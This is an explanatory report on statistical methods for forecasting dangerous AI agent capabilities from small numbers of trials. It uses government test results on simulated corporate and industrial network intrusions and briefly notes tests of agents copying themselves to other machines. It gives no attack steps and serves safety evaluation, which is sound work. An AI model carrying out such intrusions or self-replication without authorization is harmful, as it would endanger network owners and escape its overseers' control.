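# Forecasting dangerous AI agent capabilities from small numbers of trials per model

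## What is being forecast, and what do the records look like?

Dangerous-capability testing means checking whether a new AI model could carry out, or help a person carry out, a seriously harmful task such as breaking into a company's computer network. Government institutes and AI companies repeat the same tests on each new model, both to judge that model and to estimate how fast the capability is growing and when it will pass a level that calls for new precautions. Their records are short, since on the hardest tests a model often gets ten attempts, and sometimes only five.

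*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, many people who would like to break into a network lack the expertise, and a model that can run the whole intrusion removes that constraint. Such a capability is agentic because the model issues commands, reads the results and chooses its next action without a person guiding it. Intrusion is the best-documented case, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures whether agents can copy themselves to other machines. It reported that success rates on those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

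### Why there are so few trials

Tests of agents are long because the agent has to complete a chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Each trial has a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may read and write. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) AISI sets the cap at 100 million tokens for its simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one trial of that length costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

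Ten trials with Opus therefore cost about $850, and a hundred would cost $8,500. These sums are not large for a government laboratory, so the price of one test on one model cannot be the whole explanation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* attributes the expense to scale, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each. The trials must then be run again for every new model.

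Time is probably as limited as money. AISI often tests a model before its release, using a version the developer supplies, and results are less useful after the launch. The tests are also slow to build. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that specialists spent five months on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

Short records are common even where single trials are easy to run. AISI has a large suite of self-contained hacking exercises. On the easier ones, its older results average ten runs, and its results for models from GPT-5 onward average five. In its work on token budgets, AISI said its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

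### Three targets

If a model completes a test in three of ten trials, its observed success rate is 30%. Its true rate, which can't be observed directly, is the probability that it would succeed on one further trial under the same conditions. Estimating the true rate is the least ambitious of the forecasting targets, because the model already exists and evaluators can, in principle, run the test again. With enough trials, they can estimate the rate as precisely as they want.

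A trend across model generations is harder to estimate. A generation here means one release or one tested checkpoint (a saved version of a model still under development). Each model adds only one point to the trend, however many trials it gets, so ten models with ten trials each supply a hundred trials but only ten points. Noise at each point can also look like growth. For example, two models with the same true success rate of 45% will differ by three or more successes in ten trials about one time in four. A step from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 may therefore reflect real improvement or luck.

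The date of a threshold crossing is the hardest thing to forecast. The crossing is the first generation whose true success rate reaches a level fixed in advance, say 50% (AI companies' safety frameworks also contain thresholds, usually stated in words). To date it, a forecaster has to extend the trend beyond the last model tested and then guess when the next models will appear, because generations vary in length. A crossing is also hard to recognise after it has happened. A model with a true rate of 40% will succeed at least six times in ten about one time in six, so a score of 6 of 10 does not establish that the true rate has passed 50%. AISI has fitted growth trends to its shorter exercises, but it wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

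### Statistical vocabulary

The likelihood of a candidate true success rate is the probability that a model with that rate would produce the observed results. If trials are independent and share one true rate p, the likelihood after k successes in n trials is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n trials. For example, three successes in ten trials give a likelihood of 0.27 for a true rate of 30%, 0.06 for 10% and 0.04 for 60%, so 30% fits the data best of the three, but the other two remain possible.

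An interval is a range of true rates compatible with the data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions of a Bayesian model. In its GPT-5.5 safety report, OpenAI gave AISI's results on expert-level exercises as 66.7% ± 15.9% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% ± 19.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, so the two ranges overlap widely.

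The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 30% about −0.85 and a rate of 90% about 2.2. On this scale the S-shaped logistic curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend, but an observed rate of 0 successes in 10 trials has no finite log-odds.

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible true rates that expresses what an analyst believed before the trials. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior, which expresses what the analyst should believe after the trials. For example, if an analyst starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and then sees three successes in ten trials, the posterior has a mean of one third.

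### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete an intrusion with many steps. AISI has tested more than a dozen models and checkpoints on one of its ranges, The Last Ones. This range is a useful running example because it is a single hard task that many models have attempted, with a published number of trials for each.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with around 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the agent starts with a foothold in the network but no login credentials, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Only a run that finishes all 32 steps counts as a full completion, so a run that stops at step 31 is scored as a failure, the same as one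 that stops at step 2. For this reason, AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. It is shorter than the other range but not easier. Neither the first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete it. Both got stuck in the office-network part, before reaching the industrial equipment.

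Real networks are often harder to attack than either range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A model's true success rate on The Last Ones applies only to that network and those rules. More trials would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but they would not show how the model would perform on other networks.

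The table sets out the record, with "M" standing for million tokens. Where a model has two budgets, more of its runs reached the smaller one than the larger. Some step averages are missing because AISI's posts show them as curves without printed values.

| Range | Model | Results published | Token budget | Trials | Full completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | April 2026 | 10M | 10 | 0 | – |
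| The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | April 2026 | 10M | 10 | 0 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April 2026 | 10M; 100M | 15; 5 | 0 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.1 Codex | April 2026 | 10M; 100M | 15; 5 | 0 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 10M; 100M | 15; 5 | 0 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 10M; 100M | 10; 5 | 0 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 100M | 10 | 0 | – |
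| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 100M | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 100M | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April and May 2026 | 100M | 10 | 1, then 2, then 3 | about 22 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 100M | 10 | 6 | – |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | mid-2026 | 100M | 10 | none reported | – |
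| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | mid-2026 | 100M | 10 | none reported | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 100M | not stated | 0 | – |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100M | not stated | 0 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 100M | 10 | 3 | – |

The published completion rate for GPT-5.5 tripled within weeks. OpenAI first reported one completion in ten trials. At the end of April AISI announced two in ten, which The Decoder and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* also reported, and in May AISI gave three in ten without explaining the change. AISI may have rescored the same runs, replaced some of them, or tested another version of the model; OpenAI had supplied two versions, one with fewer refusals. Three separate sets of runs would total 6 successes in 30 trials, a far better sample than any other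 in the table, but a single set scored three times would still be only ten trials. Analysts should not pool the figures without knowing which is the case.

Some zeros are also less informative than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The runs of GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 ended at 10 million, so they provide almost no evidence about whether those models could have finished with more. For Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the informative sample is the five longer runs. At the full budget, six models made 40 attempts without completing the task, and then the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in three of its ten attempts. The 40 failures should not be treated as a single sample, because each of the six models had its own true success rate.

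Average steps completed can show differences between models that the number of completed runs doesn't. Neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-4o completed a run, but Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps through the network. The averages can also mislead. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, but three of those runs reached all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18, close to the Opus 4.6 average. Much of the gap between the two models came from those three runs. Ten runs of 32 steps also can't be treated as 320 trials, because an agent that is stuck at one step rarely gets to try the next.

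Every completion in the table comes from two model families tested within about two months. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was a later version of the same model, not a new release, and AISI concluded that such versions can change its estimates of what the most advanced systems can do. AISI then tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 had and DeepSeek V4-Pro less far than Sonnet 4.5. A forecaster who plotted all the results by date would see a jump and then a fall, while one who plotted only the best model as of each date would see a jump and then no further gain on this range. AISI had meanwhile moved on to harder networks, including Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved that network in every completed run.

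## How precisely do ten or thirty trials measure one model's success rate?

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. If a model completes a task in three of ten attempts, its true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. The same observed rate over thirty trials narrows the range to about 17% to 48%, and over a hundred trials to about 22% to 40%. Comparisons between two models are even less precise, because both rates are uncertain.

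### The binomial model

These ranges use the binomial likelihood, which assumes that the trials are independent and share one true success rate. The evaluators must also fix the number of trials in advance.

Tests of AI agents can break each of these conditions. If evaluators stop at the first success, or add runs after a surprising result, the number of trials depends on the outcomes. If they pool runs with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens, the trials do not share one success rate. A fault in the test network can spoil several runs at once, and ten trials that fail together give less information than ten independent ones.

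Precision also depends on which success rate is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Suppose a model always solves five of a test's ten tasks and never solves the other five. It will score 5 of 10 every time, so its success rate on that test is exactly 50%, but a binomial interval for 5 of 10 runs from 24% to 76%. That interval is too wide for the rate on the fixed test, but reasonable for the rate on a larger population from which the ten tasks were sampled.

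Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid, on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions than between logic questions. An evaluator estimating the general success rate on table questions would therefore gain more from adding new questions than from repeating the old ones.

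### Four intervals for three successes in ten

The textbook interval uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate p̂ as if it came from a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model succeeds in three of ten trials, the standard error is 0.145 and the 95% Wald interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%. The Wald formula is weak because it estimates the error from the observed rate itself. With one success in ten trials, it gives −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no successes, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

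The Wilson interval starts from the same bell curve but uses the spread that each candidate rate p would produce. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 trials, the limits are 10.8% and 60.3%. Their midpoint is 35.6% rather than 30% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the results. This pulls the estimate towards 50% and keeps the limits between 0 and 100%.

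The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For three successes in ten trials, its lower limit is 6.7%, the success rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability.

The fourth interval is Bayesian. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, k successes in n trials give a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) posterior. For 3 of 10 this is Beta(4, 8), and its middle 95% runs from 10.9% to 61.0%. Analysts sometimes prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts slightly more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists the Jeffreys limits for 3 of 10 as 9.3% and 60.6%, so the choice of prior makes little difference here.

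The table gives the same calculation for larger samples with an observed rate of 30%.

| 95% interval | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 13.6% to 46.4% | 21.0% to 39.0% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 16.7% to 47.9% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 14.7% to 49.4% | 21.2% to 40.0% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 16.7% to 48.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |

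The Wilson interval is 50 percentage points wide at ten trials, 31 at thirty and 18 at a hundred. Width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many. Different methods of calculating the interval also give closer results as samples grow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses an example of 300 positive cases in 2,000 texts, where the normal approximation gives an interval of 13.4% to 16.6%. The Wilson interval for the same counts is 13.5% to 16.6%.

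### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, which can be checked by simulation because the true rate is known there.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran such a check for language-model tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). They computed the competing intervals for all 80,000 sets and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

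The normal approximation's 95% intervals covered the true rate well under 95% of the time at small sample sizes, and only 92.5% of the time even at 100 trials. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, also did badly. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the normal approximation below a few hundred data points, though they deliberately set no exact cutoff.

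The main simulation favors the Bayesian interval because the true success rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. The simulation was therefore repeated with rates clustered around the middle, near the top or near the bottom. In these tests, the Bayesian intervals were too wide at small sample sizes, which is a safer error than being too narrow.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage at particular success rates. If a model's true rate is 10% and it gets ten trials, the normal approximation's 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. This is mainly because the model fails every trial in 35% of experiments, which produces an interval containing only zero. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time. The normal approximation's coverage does not improve steadily with more trials. Brown and colleagues calculated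 that for a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found larger shortfalls in coverage in a simulation with twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, many of them near the extremes. The normal approximation's coverage was 69% at 15 trials, 80% at 30 and 91% at 100, while the Wilson interval's was about 95% or 96% at every size. The two methods differed less in samples drawn from real benchmark results, where coverage at 15 trials was 85% for the normal approximation and 96% for Wilson. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval from ten trials upward, but the paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials, which would exclude many of AISI's records on its cyber ranges.

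The Wilson interval is less reliable at very low success rates. With ten trials and a true rate just under 1.8%, its coverage drops to about 84%, because a single success puts the lower limit above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. That is good advice for describing a model's success rate. But in a safety decision, an upper limit that is too low could lead a developer to skip a precaution, so Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage may be worth an interval a few percentage points wider.

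Some published ranges are not any of these intervals. For example, AISI's chart of steps completed on The Last Ones shades the area between each model's best and worst run. Adding runs can only widen that band, whereas a confidence interval narrows with more runs.

### Comparing two models

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 trials and the newer checkpoint in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. Every way of distributing the nine successes among the twenty trials would then be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

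The previous step, from 0 of 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 3 of 10, was not significant either (p = 0.21). The increase over both steps, from 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6 to 6 of 10 for the newer checkpoint, was significant (p = 0.011). The results therefore support an improvement over the two steps together much better than over either step alone. After a score of 0 of 10, the next model needs at least five successes in ten trials for a significant result, and after 3 of 10 it needs at least nine.

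A high p-value does not mean that two models are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues mention a score interval for the difference between two success rates, calculated from the Wilson limits of each rate. For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, this interval runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better, so the data are compatible with no change and with a very large one.

Fisher's test is also conservative in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw pairs of rates from the two Beta posteriors and count how often the second exceeds the first. Their method gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher true rate. For Opus 4.6 and the first checkpoint, the probability is 95%. This evidence looks much stronger than p-values of 0.37 and 0.21, and part of the difference comes from the prior. Under independent uniform priors, two neighbouring models are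 as likely to have rates of 10% and 90% as 10% and 12%. An analyst who expected successive models to be similar would usually get lower probabilities.

### How many trials would be enough?

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For two true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual formula for the number of trials per model, at 80% power and a 5% significance level, is:

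n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a true success rate of 10% from one of 30% takes 62 trials of each model by this formula, and about ten more with Fisher's test. Distinguishing 30% from 60% takes 42 trials of each. AISI gives a figure of $85 per run for Opus on its ranges, so 62 trials would cost about $5,300 per model.

Ten or thirty trials per model are often too few to detect even a threefold difference in success rate. If two models have true rates of 10% and 30%, Fisher's exact test will find a significant difference about 6% of the time with ten trials each and about 37% of the time with thirty.

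Very large jumps are much easier to detect. If the true rate rises from 10% to 90%, seven trials of each model detect the difference 84% of the time, and twelve of each almost always do. Ten trials per model are therefore reasonable for detecting a sudden jump in capability, but too few to reliably track a capability that grows by 10 or 20 percentage points with each model.

### First successes

AISI's April 2026 evaluation recorded the first full completion of The Last Ones by any model. If the scoring is right, one completion proves that a model can carry out the whole chain of steps without help, and that its true success rate is above zero. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

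The same event is much weaker evidence that the new model has a higher rate than the one before it. If two models share a true rate of 7%, there is a one-in-four chance that the first fails all ten of its trials and the second succeeds at least once in ten. In a long enough series of models with the same low rate, one will be the first to succeed, and that success will attract attention to it.

Three completions are better evidence of a change than one. A result of 0 of 10 followed by 3 of 10 is about ten times more likely if the two models have success rates of 0% and 30% than if both have a rate of 15%. For 3 of 10 followed by 6 of 10, the same comparison gives a ratio of only about 2.5. Both ratios overstate the evidence for a change because they compare the best-fitting pair of rates, chosen after seeing the results, with the best-fitting single rate.

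Comparing Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 trials with all 40 earlier failures at the full token budget gives a p-value of 0.006, but those failures came from six different models. The result is good evidence that the seven models did not all have the same true success rate, though few people would have believed they did. It does not show how much Mythos Preview improved on its closest predecessor.

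The newer checkpoint succeeded at Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI did not state how many attempts the earlier one had, so nobody outside AISI can calculate the p-value. It would again be 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint had failed all of ten attempts, and about 0.01 if it had failed all of thirty.

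## What can be inferred when a model has never succeeded?

A model that fails every trial may still have a substantial true success rate. After ten straight failures, the true rate could be as high as 26%, and after thirty it could still be about 9.5%. Evaluators have tried to learn more from failed trials by testing parts of the task separately, giving the agent measured amounts of help, and recording how far it gets. These methods all depend on assumptions about how the parts relate to the whole, and some of those assumptions have failed in tests.

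### The upper limit after n failures

If a model's true success rate is p and its trials are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that outcome would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

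| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These limits are one-sided because the lower limit is zero when every trial has failed. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after ten failures is higher, at 31%. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian 95% upper limit is 24% and the posterior mean is 8%.

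On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs, so its true success rate could have been 26%, not far below the 30% that Mythos Preview later scored. Four earlier models also never succeeded, but they had only five runs each at the full token budget, so the upper limit on each model's true rate is 45%.

Ruling out low success rates takes many more trials. An evaluator needs 59 straight failures to put the upper limit on the success rate below 5%, 299 to put it below 1%, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. At AISI's figure of $85 per run, 299 trials would cost about $25,000 and 3,000 would cost about $255,000, for one model on one task.

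### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had already finished the earlier ones, run it several times from there, and record the share of runs that pass. The prepared starting point can be a solution written by a person or a copy of a run in which the model got that far. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate for the whole task:

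P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the same calculation, with a Beta distribution for each milestone.

Suppose a task has four milestones, with true pass rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The pass rate for the whole task is then 1.2%, and there is an 89% chance that ten complete trials would all fail. Ten short runs at each milestone would usually include some successes at every milestone. Multiplying the four observed pass rates would give an estimate for the whole task with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for ten complete trials. The forty short runs need not use more compute than the ten complete trials, since each covers only part of the task.

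The method can set an upper limit on the probability of success even if every short run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analysed a task with four milestones and ten failures at each. By its formula, the probability of passing all four in one unbroken sequence is at most about 0.006%, with 97.5% confidence. Ten failures on the complete task would give a limit of 31% at the same confidence. The agent's chance of eventually completing the task can be much higher if it can retry and keep its progress after a failure.

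Such a low limit assumes that success rates in real use never exceed those measured from the prepared starting points, whatever happened earlier in the run. This is a strong assumption, and the short runs do not test it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden factor, such as a good initial plan, makes every stage succeed in 10% of runs and fail in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would find a 10% pass rate at each, and multiplying these would give 1%, but the agent would complete the whole task 10% of the time.

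*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten computer tasks with two to eight milestones each. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, the older GPT-3.5. The tasks were easy enough to run end to end, so the method's estimates could be checked against the true success rate. The agent made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

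The estimates were good when a complete run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order, and the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and the measured rate was above the interval on seven of them. The estimates averaged 44%, while the measured rates averaged 58%.

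The milestone method's estimates were too low because it counts only one route to the answer, and agents found others. For example, one task was a scavenger hunt through folders of text files, where each file had a puzzle that led to the next. The milestone estimate of the success rate was 39%, but the agent gave the right final answer 79% of the time.

The largest relative error was on the only task with a very low success rate, which is the kind of task the method is meant for. The agent had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It succeeded in 3 of 100 complete trials, while the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as 1%, but even that would be ten times the estimate. Underestimates like this should worry safety evaluators because they make a model look less capable than it is. The bias is probably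 smaller for tasks with only one practical route.

### The expert best-of-N method

For milestones that the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed measuring how much help it needs. At each step the model generates N possible next actions, and evaluators sort them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)).

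The first three positions therefore count as probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the probabilities over an endless list add up to one. The estimate for the task is the product of the probabilities for its steps. If the expert picks positions 1, 2 and 1 in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%.

This calculation underestimates the chance of success on easy steps because the factor for a step can never exceed one half, even if almost every action on the list would work. In one trivial test task, the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96 of 100 trials, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is about one half to the eighth power.

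Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were far too low on all ten tasks. The estimates averaged 3% and none exceeded 14%, while the measured success rates averaged 58%. The estimates also correlated little with the measured rates. Each estimate came from only three guided runs, but more runs would not remove the bias.

Rescaling the estimates would not work either. Adding a trivial step, such as printing a line of text, halves the estimate without making the task noticeably harder, so a long easy task and a short hard one can receive the same estimate. The final estimate is therefore not a usable success rate, though guided runs may still help evaluators find the steps where an agent gets stuck.

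### Why steady progress can look like a jump

If a long task has 32 equally hard, independent steps and an agent passes each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^32. Models can therefore go from no completions to frequent ones without a sudden change in ability.

| Success per step | Success on all 32 steps | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one completion in ten trials |
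|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | over 99.9% |

If a model's success rate per step rose from 80% to 90%, it would probably still fail all ten trials. A further rise to 95% would increase its completion rate for the whole task from 3% to 19%, and evaluators would probably see its first success.

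Similar arithmetic is behind a long debate about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is roughly that chance to the power L, which rises much more sharply. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not really true.

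Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted only exact answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were above chance on exact answers, which had not shown up in smaller tests. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

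Models with true success rates of 0.1% and 3% on a dangerous task will both usually score 0 out of 10, so a thirtyfold improvement can go unnoticed in a test this small.

Critics have questioned whether the smoother scores measure the right thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) considers two models that each give the same probabilities whatever the question. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, but their Brier scores, which measure squared error in the probabilities, can differ greatly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, still jumps when the metric is changed.

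Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion that emergence is an illusion. Many real tasks require a long series of correct steps, and people often don't know how to divide a task into predictable parts before someone has solved it. This objection matters for cyber ranges, where all-or-nothing scoring is realistic because an intruder who stops at step 31 has not reached the database. Schaeffer and colleagues explain well why completions can appear suddenly, but forecasters can use that explanation only if they have a smoother measure that reliably predicts completion.

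A model that has never succeeded might still show measurable progress internally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for internal signs of progress that change before performance visibly jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses known precursors to forecast when an ability will appear during training, but warns that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

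### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

The average number of steps completed is the obvious smoother measure for The Last Ones, and it showed clear progress among models that never completed the range. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven such models, released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. If all steps were equally hard and independent, those averages would mean that the chance of success on each step had risen from about 63% to 91%.

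Predicting completions from steps is harder. For each of four models, the prediction in the table is p³², where p is the success rate per step that would produce the model's average number of steps at 100 million tokens. The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 figures in April 2026. The figures for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

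| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Predicted completion rate | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Each result could be bad luck by itself, but all four are below the prediction. The predicted rates imply about 14 completions in the 40 trials, but the models completed six. If those rates were right, six or fewer completions would occur about 0.4% of the time.

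The failed runs also got further than the calculation predicts. Mythos Preview's seven failures averaged about 18 steps, compared with a predicted average of about 13. Both differences suggest that some steps are harder than others, and that many runs get through the early part of the network and then stop at a few difficult points.

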